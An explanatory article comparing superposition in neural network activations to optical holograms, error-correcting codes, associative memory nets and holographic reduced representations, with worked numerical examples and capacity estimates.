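# Holograms and error-correcting codes as analogies for superposition in neural networks

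## What holograms, error-correcting codes and superposition are

An artificial neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a picture, into lists of numbers called activations. Each number belongs to one unit, or neuron, and a list of m numbers is a point in a space of m dimensions. Researchers who study the insides of networks look in these activations for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that neurons that each stand for one feature seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations.

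This kind of storage can be compared to two older inventions, holograms and error-correcting codes. In a hologram, every part of a photographic plate can record the whole scene. An error-correcting code adds extra symbols to a message so that a receiver can restore it if it is damaged. Both comparisons imply more than packing many features into few neurons. A network that resembles a hologram, as William Benzon has argued language models do, should survive the loss of some of its parts, and one that resembles an error-correcting code should remove noise from its own activations. Whether either expectation is reasonable depends on how holograms and codes work.

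### The optical hologram

An ordinary photograph records how bright the light is at each point of the film. But light is a wave, and the photograph loses its phase, which is the point in the wave's cycle, such as a crest or trough, at which it arrives. Phase carries the information about distance and direction. The physicist Dennis Gabor thought of a remedy at Easter 1947, while he was trying to improve the electron microscope. Gabor (1971) writes in *Holography, 1948-1971* that a photograph loses the phase because there is nothing to compare it with, so he added a second wave as a standard.

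In the modern version, a laser beam is split in two. One part, the object beam, lights the scene and scatters from it onto a photographic plate. The other part, the reference beam, goes to the plate without touching the scene. The two waves reinforce each other where they arrive in step and cancel where they arrive out of step. The plate records the resulting interference pattern of light and dark, and the developed plate is the hologram, which looks like fog or noise. To read it, one removes the scene and shines only the reference beam through the plate. In their textbook account, *Holography*, Ling, Sanny and Moebs compare the plate's dark and clear regions to a collection of diffraction gratings, which are fine rulings that bend light by an amount that depends on their spacing. The bent light leaves the plate as light from the scene would have, so a viewer sees the scene in depth and can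 look around the objects in front by moving their head.

The algebra behind this is short. Let R and O be complex numbers that give the strength and phase of the reference and object waves at one point of the plate. The plate responds to intensity, which is

|R + O|² = |R|² + |O|² + R\*O + RO\*

where the star reverses the phase. Suppose that the developed plate passes light in proportion to this record. Shining R through it multiplies every term by R, and the third term becomes |R|²O, which is the object wave again, up to a constant. Feleppa, in *Biomedical Applications of Holography*, goes through the same steps for real photographic emulsion, where the proportionality holds only over part of the range of exposures. The fourth term becomes R²O\* and gives a second image. In Gabor's early holograms the second image lay in line with the first and disturbed it. The cure that Leith and Upatnieks,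 in *Wavefront Reconstruction Photography*, describe is to bring in the reference beam at an angle, so that the two images leave the plate in different directions.

A rough object scatters light from each of its points over a wide cone, so each patch of the plate receives light from every point visible from there. This is why a fragment can show the whole scene. But this property depends on the lighting. In the early holograms, made with regular illumination, the information about the object was confined to a small area of the plate. A transparency does not scatter light by itself, so it has to be lit through something like frosted glass to spread the information out. Any piece of such a diffuse hologram reproduces the whole object, Gabor says, "only with more noise", provided the piece is large enough to contain the object's diffraction pattern.

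The image also becomes less sharp. Feleppa explains that a hologram's resolution, like a lens's, depends on its useful aperture, the width of plate that contributes to the image. The finest detail it can separate is roughly the wavelength times the distance to the object, divided by that width. For red laser light and an object 30 centimetres away, a piece 40 millimetres wide can in principle separate details of about 0.005 millimetres, while a piece 3 millimetres wide can separate details no smaller than about 0.06 millimetres. Leith and Upatnieks photographed a toy tank using areas of these two widths on one hologram. The photographs taken through the 3-millimetre area showed the tank from below or above, depending on which part of the plate they lit, so a small fragment also limits the choice of viewpoints. Cutting the hologram doesn't reduce sharpness as long as the remaining piece is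 wider than the useful aperture, which the grain of the film often limits.

One plate can hold several scenes if each is recorded with the reference beam at a different angle. Leith and Upatnieks soon stored twelve pictures in one emulsion, and Gabor reported in 1971 that 100 or even 300 printed pages fitted into the area that ordinary photography would need for one. He also noted that a grain of dust or a scratch can spoil a checkerboard of bits on microfilm but hardly affects a diffuse hologram. People were already asking whether human memory is holographic, since much of a brain can be destroyed without erasing every trace of a memory. Gabor thought the similarity was "functional only, but certainly not structural", a distinction that matters just as much for artificial networks.

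### Error-correcting codes

To help a message survive a noisy channel, a sender can add redundancy by using more symbols than the message needs. In the simplest scheme, the three-fold repetition code, the sender transmits 000 for a 0 and 111 for a 1. These two strings are the codewords, the only valid patterns. If 010 arrives, at least one bit must have flipped. The decoder, which recovers the message, takes a majority vote and returns 0.

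This works because the codewords are far apart. The distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, and the minimum distance of a code is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords. The repetition code has a minimum distance of 3. If one bit flips, the resulting string is at distance 1 from the transmitted codeword and distance 2 from the other, so choosing the nearest codeword corrects the error. In general, a code with minimum distance D can correct any number of flips below D/2. It can also fill in up to D − 1 missing symbols if the receiver knows which ones are missing.

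Repetition is expensive, since two thirds of the symbols carry nothing new. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published a cheaper scheme in 1950. The Hamming (7,4) code protects four message bits with three check bits. Number the seven positions from 1 to 7 and put the message in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 are then chosen so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

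| Check | Positions in the group |
|---|---|
| First | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Second | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| Third | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The message 1011 becomes the codeword 0110011. If the bit in position 5 flips in transit, the receiver gets 0110111. The first and third groups now contain an odd number of ones, while the second still contains an even number. The three checks are assigned the values 1, 2 and 4, and the values of the failed checks add up to the position of the error, which here is 1 + 4 = 5. The decoder then flips that bit back. The same method corrects any single flipped bit, including a check bit.

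The Hamming code uses 16 of the 128 seven-bit strings as codewords, again with a minimum distance of 3. Each codeword and its seven neighbours one flip away make a group of eight, and 16 × 8 = 128, so every possible string is either a codeword or one flip from exactly one codeword. If each bit flips independently with a chance of 1 percent, at least one of four unprotected bits is flipped about 3.9 percent of the time. The Hamming code reduces this failure rate to about 0.2 percent by sending seven bits. Sending each bit three times reduces it to about 0.12 percent but takes twelve bits.

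The protection ends abruptly when a second bit flips. If positions 5 and 6 both flip in the example, the failed checks point to position 3, which was correct. The decoder flips that bit, producing the valid codeword 0100101, and returns the message 0101, which has three of its four bits wrong.

### Features as overlapping directions

A code has symbols to spare and spends them on protection. Superposition starts from a shortage: there are more features than dimensions to put them in. The usual model treats each feature as a direction in the space of activations. If feature i has the value fᵢ on some input and its direction is the vector wᵢ, the activation vector is the weighted sum

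h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

with d features in m dimensions. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input. Only the step from their values to the activations is a plain sum.

The simplest decoder reads feature i back by taking the inner product of h with wᵢ, which measures how far h points along that direction. If all directions have length 1, the result is fᵢ plus a contribution from every other active feature, in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with wᵢ. These unwanted contributions are called interference. Interference vanishes when the directions are all perpendicular, but m dimensions can hold only m perpendicular directions, so with more than m features, some must overlap.

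Overlap alone is easy to achieve, because one can draw any number of arrows in a plane. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore adopts a definition that also requires a single decoder to be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Whether a network has features in superposition thus depends on the decoder one allows and on which features tend to occur together.

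For example, three features can be represented in a plane by directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, so that the inner product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference. A ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, removes them, leaving 1, 0, 0. Recovery is exact whatever the strength of the active feature.

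If the first two features are both active with value 1, each reduces the other's reading by 0.5. The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the ReLU changes the −1 to 0. The decoder therefore identifies the right features, but at half their true strength. A better decoder could recover both values exactly, because h lies in the wedge between two of the directions whenever at most two features are active and none is negative. If all three features are equally active, the three arrows cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no feature is active. As Shi and colleagues observe, no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

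The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. Suppose each of the three features is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others. Then about 99 percent of the inputs with any active feature have just one, and the ReLU decoder gets those exactly right.

The nonlinear step is necessary. Shi and colleagues analyze an even smaller case, in which two on-or-off features share a single dimension, one raising its value and the other lowering it. The best linear decoder explains half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Adding a ReLU to each readout raises that share to about 99 percent when each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks trained on artificial sparse data learn arrangements like this, though the researchers say it is very unclear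 how far their results apply to real networks.

A ReLU also corrects much less error than a code's decoder does. If a little noise changes the readings in the one-feature case to 1.1, −0.55 and −0.55, the ReLU still sets the two inactive features to zero, but it passes the 1.1 through unchanged. A decoder could restore it to 1 only if it were built to treat 1 as a valid value and 1.1 as an invalid one.

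### Distributed storage and superposition

Descriptions of holograms emphasize that each item is spread over the whole plate. The corresponding idea in a network is distributed storage, in which each feature involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. Distributed storage and superposition can each occur without the other, though they are easily confused.

If two features each have their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and rotating back recovers everything. In the same way, a thousand features on a thousand neurons can each involve every neuron without any interference. Conversely, a layer can hold twice as many features as dimensions without spreading any of them out, if each neuron carries two features, one that pushes its value up and one that pushes it down.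 Destroying one neuron in that layer would wipe out its two features completely and leave the others untouched.

Rotation is the trivial case of a distributed representation. In *Distributed Representations*, an informal note, Olah (2023), who co-wrote the toy-model paper, argues that the term also covers two more substantial ideas, composition and superposition. He distinguishes them using coloured shapes, an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Thorpe. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes. One could give each of the sixteen combinations its own neuron. Composition instead uses four neurons for colour and four for shape, and represents a green square by switching on "green" and "square". The green square is distributed over two neurons, but each of the eight features has its own neuron, so nothing overlaps. A third option is to number the combinations from 0 to 15 and write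 the number in binary on four neurons. Olah calls this maximal superposition, with sixteen items in four dimensions and no neuron that means "green". A linear readout can no longer pick out most colours or shapes, and the code cannot represent a red circle and a blue square at once, which sixteen separate neurons could do easily.

Composition and superposition use the same limited set of activation patterns, so more of one leaves less room for the other. A group of m on-or-off neurons has 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n can be at most m. Features that never occur together need only one pattern each, so up to 2ᵐ of them fit. Real features fall in between. They are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at a time, so most combinations hardly ever occur and the patterns they would have used are free for more features.

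### Five claims to test

When we say a network is like a hologram or an error-correcting code, we make several claims, and some could be true while others are false. Five of them can be tested separately.

1. Items are overlaid in one medium. This belongs to holograms, where a dozen pictures can share an emulsion. It does not belong to codes, because a block holds one codeword at a time. Adding two Hamming codewords bit by bit gives another valid codeword, and no decoder can tell from the sum which two went in. For a network, the claim is superposition itself.

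2. Each item is spread over all parts. A diffuse hologram fits this well and a code fits it loosely: in the Hamming code each message bit affects three or four of the seven positions. In a network one would check whether a feature's direction has sizeable components on many neurons.

3. Damage degrades gracefully, so that everything gets a little worse and no particular item disappears. This is typical of holograms. A code loses nothing up to its limit and a great deal just beyond it. The test for a network is to remove units and see how the losses are distributed.

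4. A partial cue recalls the whole. Both do this, by different means. In a hologram any wave can serve as the reference beam if it "correlates sharply with itself", in Gabor's words, and he mentions holograms that produce a person's signature from a portrait and the portrait from the signature. One half of a scene can in the same way act as the reference for the other half. A code fills in symbols that are missing from known places, up to two of the seven in Hamming's. A language model that continues a passage from its opening words is an obvious candidate for comparison.

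5. Noise is actively corrected. Only codes do this. A decoder has a list of valid patterns and moves a damaged one to the nearest. A hologram has no such list, and it returns whatever wave its remaining fringes produce. Against speckle, the graininess that laser light gives to rough objects, Gabor could suggest only averaging over larger areas, which throws away wanted detail along with the unwanted. In a network one would disturb the activations slightly and see whether later layers undo the disturbance.

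As damage increases, a system that actively corrects slight damage performs perfectly at first and then drops sharply, while a system that degrades gracefully declines steadily from the start. An experimenter who damages a network by degrees therefore learns more from the shape of its performance curve than from the fact that it still works.

### Two confusions over words

"Interference" means nearly opposite things in optics and in neural network research. A holographic plate records an image as an interference pattern, and the image could not be recovered without the cross terms R\*O and RO\*. In a network, interference is the error that overlapping features cause in one another's readings, and the network would do better without it. The optical counterpart of that error is crosstalk, which occurs when several pictures are stored in one emulsion and the beam meant for one faintly brings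 up another.

The other confusion is with the "holographic principle", a conjecture in the theory of gravity. The conjecture is that everything inside a region of space can be completely described on the region's boundary, which has one dimension fewer. Since about 2015 physicists have also described the relation between interior and boundary as a quantum error-correcting code, so holography and error correction appear together in that literature too. That work is about spacetime, and its results are not evidence about how neural networks store features.

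## Theory: memories that work like holograms

People first compared memory to a hologram because brains withstand damage so well. In the 1920s the psychologist Karl Lashley taught rats to run mazes, removed parts of their cortex and tested what they remembered. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* describes one of his experiments, on 19 rats with injuries to between 14 and 50 percent of the cortex. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) reported that memory loss was proportional to the size of the injury and, within wide limits, independent of its location.

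A cut hologram behaves like this, but so would many other ways of storing memories. Lashley allowed that the cells for a habit might simply be scattered widely and evenly through the cortex. A habit that relied on sight, smell and touch, each with its own place in the brain, could also fade gradually as the injuries grew. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he concluded in 1950 that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, rather than across all of it.

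Lashley had also suggested, and then given up, the idea that each memory is a pattern of vibrations in the brain. *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (Willshaw, 1971) describes a problem for any theory that needs continuous electrical activity. People keep their memories through epileptic seizures, and cooling or anaesthesia can nearly stop the brain's electrical activity without seriously harming memory. Holography seemed to avoid this problem, since a developed plate is a lasting record and needs no waves until someone reads it. The physicist Pieter van Heerden was apparently the first to draw the parallel, in 1963.

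The theory's best-known advocate was the neuroscientist Karl Pribram, who had worked with Lashley. In *The Neurophysiology of Remembering* (1969), Pribram described experiments on monkeys and suggested that memory may take the form of interference patterns like those in laser holograms. He thought the waves occurred in the fine branches of nerve cells and that the brain contains many small holograms rather than a single large one. The theory got little attention at the time. It also faced a practical objection, which is easiest to see in a worked-out model.

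### The holophone

Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to the study of the mind, published that model in 1968. His holophone stores signals that unfold in time, such as a tune. It has a large bank of resonators, each tuned to a narrow band of frequencies like a piano string and each feeding its own amplifier. To store a signal, one plays it into the device and turns up each amplifier in proportion to the energy its resonator picked up. Storing further signals adjusts the same amplifiers. When a fragment of a stored signal is played later, the device produces a noisy version of the rest. The amplifier settings record only how strong each frequency was, and the fragment supplies the timing. Gabor (1968), in *Holographic Model of Temporal Recall*, agreed that the holophone was a temporal analogue of holography and proposed his own model, which he considered a closer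 analogue.

The noise in recall is severe. Willshaw shows that for random signals, the ratio of the recalled signal's power to the noise's power equals the length of the cue divided by the total length of all the stored signals. This ratio is always below one because a cue is only a fragment of one stored signal. When he and Longuet-Higgins stored ten random signals of 151 values each and gave the holophone a cue of 76 values, the formula predicted a ratio of 0.050. Their simulations gave 0.037 with one set of signals and 0.045 with another. The holophone is much better at recognizing whether a known fragment occurs in a signal, because the matching values all add up to one tall spike.

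### An associative memory without waves

In *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (1969), Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins claimed that other devices could improve on the features that made holograms attractive as a model of memory. They doubted that a brain could split its input into frequencies accurately enough, or overcome such a weak signal. Their model therefore kept the correlation between patterns but did not use waves.

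They start with a set of black cards with pinholes, an example that Willshaw's thesis also works through. Suppose card A has two holes and card B has three. Light that passes through both makes six spots on a third card, C, one for each pair of holes, and the experimenter punches a hole at each spot. To recall A, the experimenter shines light backwards through C and then B. The six holes in C and the three in B give 18 rays. Six of these retrace their paths and arrive in two groups of three, where A had its holes. The other twelve land elsewhere. Barring coincidences, a detector that responds only to three or more rays recovers A perfectly. The record is spread out, since each hole in A leaves three holes in C. C can also hold the records of many pairs of cards on top of one another.

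The paper then replaces the cards with a grid of wires called the associative net. Horizontal lines carry the cue, vertical lines carry the answer, and each crossing has a switch that is initially off. To store a pair of patterns, one activates the lines of both and turns on every switch where two active lines cross. These switches then stay on. To recall an answer, one activates the cue lines, and each answer line counts how many of them reach it through a switch that is on. The answer line fires if that count equals the number of lines in the cue. In a nervous system, the lines would be nerve fibres and the switches would be synapses.

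The paper's own example has eight lines each way and stores four pairs:

| Cue lines | Answer lines |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 7 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 3, 4, 8 |

The four pairs turn on 32 of the 64 switches. Three of the cues bring back the right answer. The cue 1, 2, 3 brings back 3, 4, 6 and 7, but line 3 should not be there. This error is crosstalk between stored items, which can occur even in a memory that doesn't use light. The pairs in the last two rows happen to have turned on all three switches that connect those cue lines to answer line 3.

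Suppose that every switch on cue line 2 fails and that the threshold drops by one for cues that use this line. The cues 2, 5, 8 and 2, 4, 6 still work perfectly, and so does 1, 3, 7, which does not use line 2. No pair is lost, but recall gets worse for the pair that was already the least secure, whose cue 1, 2, 3 now gives two false lines instead of one.

How much can a large net hold? Let there be N lines each way and M active lines in each pattern. After R random pairs, the fraction p of switches that are on satisfies

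1 − p = exp(−RM²/N²)

If a fraction p of the switches are on, an answer line fires by mistake with probability of about pᴹ, because all M of its relevant switches must be on. There are nearly N lines that could do this, so each recall produces about one false line when Npᴹ = 1. At this error rate, the net can return the most information when half the switches are on. Then M is log₂N, and the net stores ln 2, or about 0.69, bits per switch. An ordinary, non-associative computer memory could store at most one bit per switch.

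Only very large nets approach that limit. A net with 1,024 input lines and 1,024 output lines, with ten active in each pattern, holds about 7,300 pairs. Willshaw calculates that it stores 0.53 bits per switch, about 76 percent of the limit. The patterns have to be sparse, with about 1 percent of the lines active. A net must hold fewer pairs than this maximum if it has to tolerate damage or slightly wrong cues.

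Most of the useful properties of a hologram do not require optics. The net stores in parallel, overlays its items, spreads each one over M² switches and can survive local damage, all without waves, lenses or phases. Unlike a hologram or the pinhole device, however, it cannot recognize a pattern that has been shifted sideways and return a shifted answer. Van Heerden also objected that the noise of a hologram need not be as bad as its critics supposed. But this defended the hologram only as one efficient memory among several. Since the net could also survive damage, damage tolerance was no longer evidence that a memory works by waves.

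### Adding vectors and reading one back

The arithmetic becomes simpler if the store is just a sum. Take K random vectors in N dimensions. Each coordinate is +1/√N or −1/√N with equal chance, so every vector has length 1. Add them all up:

s = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

To find out whether v₁ is in the store, take the inner product of s with v₁:

s·v₁ = 1 + (v₂·v₁ + … + v_K·v₁)

The 1 is the signal and the bracket is the noise. Each product in the bracket is a sum of N random terms, each +1/N or −1/N, so it has mean zero and variance N × 1/N² = 1/N. The K − 1 products are independent, so the noise has standard deviation √((K − 1)/N). With N = 1,000 and K = 50, this is √0.049, or about 0.22, so the signal is about 4.5 times the standard deviation of the noise.

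Discarding any half of the coordinates reduces the signal to 0.5, because each coordinate contributed an equal share. The variance of the noise also halves, so the standard deviation falls only by a factor of √2.

| | All 1,000 coordinates | Any 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Chance of missing a stored vector, with the threshold halfway between 0 and the signal | 1.2% | 5.5% |

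As with a cut hologram, all fifty vectors are still there, but reading any of them has become less reliable by the same amount. In general, keeping a fraction q of the coordinates multiplies the ratio by √q, so keeping a tenth of them leaves a ratio of 1.4. The sum has no equivalent of the sharpness and viewpoints lost when a plate is cut, because the coordinates of a random vector have no spatial order and any half of them is as good as another.

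The formula also explains why the holophone recalled so badly and recognized so well. When v₁ is read from the sum one coordinate at a time, each coordinate contains one part signal to 49 parts noise, measured in power. The inner product pools a thousand of these readings, which raises the power ratio to 1,000/49, or about 20, the square of 4.5. Pooling requires knowing beforehand which vector to look for, so it helps with recognition but not with recall.

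### Holographic reduced representations

A plain sum therefore lets a reader check whether a given item is present, but not retrieve an item the reader can't name. Retrieval requires an address, as a hologram requires a reference beam. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, developed in the 1990s, provide such addresses, called keys. Items and keys are random vectors of the same length N.

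The first step is binding, which combines a key k and an item x into one vector z by circular convolution:

z_j = k₀x_j + k₁x_{j−1} + … + k_{N−1}x_{j−N+1}

The subscripts run from 0 to N − 1 and wrap around, so −1 means the last position. Like k and x, z has N coordinates, and each one mixes all the coordinates of k and x. For example, if the key k is (½, ½, ½, −½) and the item x is (4, 0, 2, 0), the first coordinate of z is ½·4 + ½·0 + ½·2 − ½·0 = 3. The full vector z is (3, 1, 3, −1), which doesn't resemble the item.

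Unbinding takes the same key and runs the shifts in the opposite direction:

y_j = k₀z_j + k₁z_{j+1} + … + k_{N−1}z_{j+N−1}

In the example, the first coordinate is ½·3 + ½·1 + ½·3 + ½·1 = 4, and the full result is (4, 0, 2, 0), the original item. Recovery is exact because this key has an inner product of zero with every shifted copy of itself. For a long random key, these products are small but not zero, so the recovered item is noisy.

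The key plays the same role as the reference beam, as splitting each vector into frequencies shows. Let the complex numbers K and X represent the strength and phase of the key and the item at one frequency. Convolution multiplies them to give KX. Unbinding multiplies the result by K\*, the complex conjugate of K, to give |K|²X, which is the item scaled by |K|². In a hologram, the useful part of the record at each point on the plate is R\*O, where R is the reference beam and O is the light from the object. Shining the reference beam on the plate again multiplies this by R to give |R|²O. The algebra is the same, except that a hologram applies the conjugate during recording and the vector memory applies it during retrieval. A good reference beam is about equally bright over the whole plate, so |R|² hardly distorts the image. For a random key, |K|² varies from one frequency to the next, which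 is one source of the noise in the retrieved item.

Several bound pairs can share one vector. The previous section described a binary code that could not represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time. With colours as keys and shapes as items, the scene becomes

t = red ⊛ circle + blue ⊛ square

where ⊛ stands for circular convolution. Swapping the shapes gives a different vector. Unbinding t with "red" returns the circle plus noise, and there is a lot of noise. For vectors with 1,000 normally distributed coordinates, scaled to length 1, the result has a squared length of about 3, of which the circle makes up 1 and the noise 2.

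The scheme therefore needs a last step, clean-up. The decoder keeps a list of all valid items, takes the inner product of the noisy result with each and returns the item with the largest value. The circle scores about 1, and every other item scores close to 0, typically within about 0.05, because the noise points in no particular direction. The decoder almost never picks the wrong item, even though two thirds of the unbinding's output was noise. The list can be a simple table or a network that settles into the nearest stored pattern, such as a Hopfield network. Plate's scheme takes the overlay, spread and key from holography and adds a decoder with a list of valid patterns, as in an error-correcting code.

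### How much a sum can hold

Holographic reduced representations are one of a family of schemes called vector symbolic architectures, which differ in how they choose and bind their random vectors. In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) found that a single equation predicts the accuracy of many of these schemes. They treat the store as a recurrent network, which updates the same N numbers at every step. The network multiplies its state by a fixed matrix W, which preserves lengths in the basic case, and adds the random vector of the next symbol. A symbol that arrived seven steps ago has been multiplied by W seven times, so the number of steps serves as its key. Reading that symbol means undoing W seven times, taking the inner product of the result with each possible symbol's vector, and picking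 the symbol with the largest product.

The reading is correct if the right symbol's score beats the scores of all the wrong ones. With D possible symbols, the chance of this is

p = ∫ φ(h) [Φ(h + s)]^(D−1) dh

where φ is the bell curve, Φ is the probability of falling below a given point on it, and s is the signal-to-noise ratio. For M stored symbols in N dimensions, s comes to about √(N/M). Suppose the symbols are 26 letters and a space, and 50 of them share 1,000 dimensions. The formula then gives an accuracy of 98.6 percent, or about 49 symbols out of 50. If half of the dimensions are lost, it gives 85 percent, or about 43 out of 50.

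Accuracy depends on N and M only through their ratio, so the number of symbols that the network can hold at a given accuracy grows linearly with N. A larger alphabet reduces this number only slightly, because the s² required for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of D.

Frady and colleagues put the maximum at about half a bit per neuron, and they found it to be about the same across many of the existing schemes. One cannot reach the maximum and also read everything correctly. In the example above, the 50 symbols amount to about 0.23 bits per dimension once the errors are taken into account. With 100 symbols in the same space the figure rises to 0.35, but 15 percent of the symbols come out wrong. The total keeps growing after the individual readings have become unreliable. Anyone who wants nearly all of them right must stop well short of the peak and leave the rest of the capacity as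 redundancy. (The half bit per neuron shouldn't be compared directly with the 0.69 bits of the associative net, which count switches, and a net with N lines each way has N² of those.)

### Where superposition fits

The activation vector of a network with superposition is also a sum, so the same noise formula applies, with K now the number of features active on one input. The network may be able to represent far more features than that. Sparsity limits errors here, as the small number of active lines does in the associative net. Consider a network with 10,000 features in random directions in 1,000 dimensions, where an active feature has the value 1 and a reading above 0.5 counts as active. With ten active features, the noise is about 0.1, so the threshold is five standard deviations away and errors are negligible. With fifty, about 1.3 percent of the inactive features cross the threshold,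 producing about 125 false features alongside the 50 real ones.

The spread matches too, if each direction involves many neurons. A random direction does, but a network learns its directions, and a learned direction can depend mostly on a few neurons. Suppose a feature's direction has equal weight on four neurons out of a thousand and none on the others. If half the neurons are removed at random, the feature has about a one-in-sixteen chance of disappearing and the same chance of losing nothing. The smooth loss by a factor of √2 is therefore a baseline for experiments that remove neurons from real models.

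Training could also produce better vectors than random choice does. Any two random vectors typically overlap by the same amount, whereas training could keep features that often occur together nearly perpendicular and let features that never occur together overlap more. Frady and colleagues trained a recurrent network to learn its own vectors, and it did no better than the random schemes. But their theory is about sequences of randomly chosen symbols, which lack the patterns of co-occurrence that training could exploit and that are common in text.

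The largest mismatch is that plain superposition has no key. Reading a feature with its own direction gives a number for how strongly the feature is active. This is recognition, the task the holophone was good at. A hologram can do it too. When the object wave lights the plate, the plate reproduces the reference beam, and a bright spot shows that the object was the right one. Most people who call a memory holographic mean the reverse, where the reference beam reproduces the whole scene. A sum of features can't do this unless something binds the features to keys.

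A sum without keys also fails to record how its features relate to each other. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a network that represents a scene by adding a "duck" vector and a "capybara" vector. The network would represent a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck in exactly the same way. This is the binding problem. Language models evidently get around it somehow, since they can distinguish who did what to whom.

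One proposal that Wattenberg and Viégas survey is additive matrix binding. The network represents an ordered pair (x, y) as

r = Ax + By

where A and B are two fixed matrices. If these are random rotations, the directions Av and Bv for the same feature v are nearly perpendicular, and one can read the feature separately for each member of the pair. Putting the duck in the first place now gives a different vector from putting it in the second. This is closer to Plate's scheme than it looks. Circular convolution with a fixed key is itself multiplication by a matrix, so his binding is a special case, and A and B serve as keys. The price is more interference, since there are now twice as many directions in the same space.

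The idea suits transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention layers copy information from other tokens' vectors and pass it through their own matrices before adding it. In this picture, each matrix writes to its own slot, and the slots overlap in one space. But Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the analogy isn't exact. Attention matrices have low rank, so they can write only to a limited set of directions. Nothing ensures that different matrices are nearly perpendicular, and the network applies nonlinear steps along the way.

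If the proposal is right, a network may contain duplicate features, which researchers could look for. Suppose a layer uses a matrix A to add to each token some information about the token before it. A feature v for toxic language would then appear in two directions, v for the present word and Av for the previous one. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. A program that searches the activations for feature directions would list them as unrelated, and the list could grow to twice its proper length or more. Subtracting Av alone might hardly reduce the model's toxicity, even if Av predicted toxicity well, because the present word may matter more for what comes next. The survey mentions reports in which the best directions for predicting behaviour differed from the best ones for changing it, but there are other possible explanations, such as a probe that has picked up a correlation.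 In 2024 Wattenberg and Viégas still regarded it as an open question whether real networks behave like their idealized example.

A transformer may also not need to store every relation in a single vector. The duck and the capybara are separate words with separate residual streams, and the relation between them could lie in how the vectors in those streams compare. Feng and Steinhardt proposed one version of this in 2023, in which the model attaches matching identification vectors to things that belong together. These work like the number on both halves of a cloakroom ticket, which matters only because it is the same on each half. A direction used this way would not correspond to anything in the input, so a search for meaningful features could easily miss it.

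## Theory: superposition measured against error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code gets its redundancy by using more symbols than its message needs. A layer in superposition has fewer dimensions than features, for example 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 features, so it is hard to see where any redundancy could come from.

But the number of features is a poor measure of how much the layer has to store. Suppose that exactly five of the 10,000 features are active on each input, and that each feature is either on or off. There are about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five features, so specifying which five are active takes log₂(8.3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 59.5 bits. According to Shi and colleagues, m dimensions can carry at most m log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits if every coordinate lies between −R and R and a reader can distinguish values at least δ apart. Even if the reader can distinguish only two values per coordinate,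 1,000 dimensions can carry 1,000 bits, nearly 17 times what the five features need. The Hamming code has far less redundancy, using seven bits for every four bits of data.

If the 10,000 features could occur in any combination, specifying which were present would take 10,000 bits. Sparsity rules out nearly all of these combinations, which creates the redundancy.

The redundancy protects the readings against noise. If the features again have random directions and a reading above 0.5 counts as active, interference from five active features has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Random noise with as much total power as the activation vector also has a standard deviation of about 0.07 in any single reading, and together the two have a standard deviation of 0.1. The threshold is still five standard deviations away, so all 10,000 readings are right more than 99 percent of the time.

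The protection shrinks as more features become active, even without added noise:

| Active features | Bits needed | Interference (standard deviation) | Inactive features read as active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.5 | 0.07 | almost none |
| 50 | 450 | 0.22 | about 125 |
| 100 | 803 | 0.32 | about 560 |
| 130 | 996 | 0.36 | about 820 |

At 130 active features, the message fills the 1,000 bits available when each coordinate takes one of two values. More closely spaced values would fit more bits, but a small disturbance could then turn one value into another. The simple readout fails much earlier. With 50 active features, it returns more false features than real ones, even though the message takes up less than half of the 1,000 bits. How much a layer can hold therefore depends heavily on the decoder.

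### Minimum distance and overlap

In superposition, the overlap between directions plays a similar role to the distance between codewords. If two directions have m coordinates, each +1/√m or −1/√m, and differ in D places, their inner product is 1 − 2D/m. A large distance therefore means a small overlap, and directions that differ in half their places are perpendicular.

Overlaps cannot all be as small as one likes. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least

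√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

This is the Welch bound, which is 0.030 for 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. The root-mean-square overlap cannot be lower than this either, and for random directions it is about 0.032, so training could hardly reduce the typical overlap. The largest overlap among the 50 million pairs of random directions is much higher, roughly 0.18. Training could remove pairs that overlap this much or assign them to features that never occur together.

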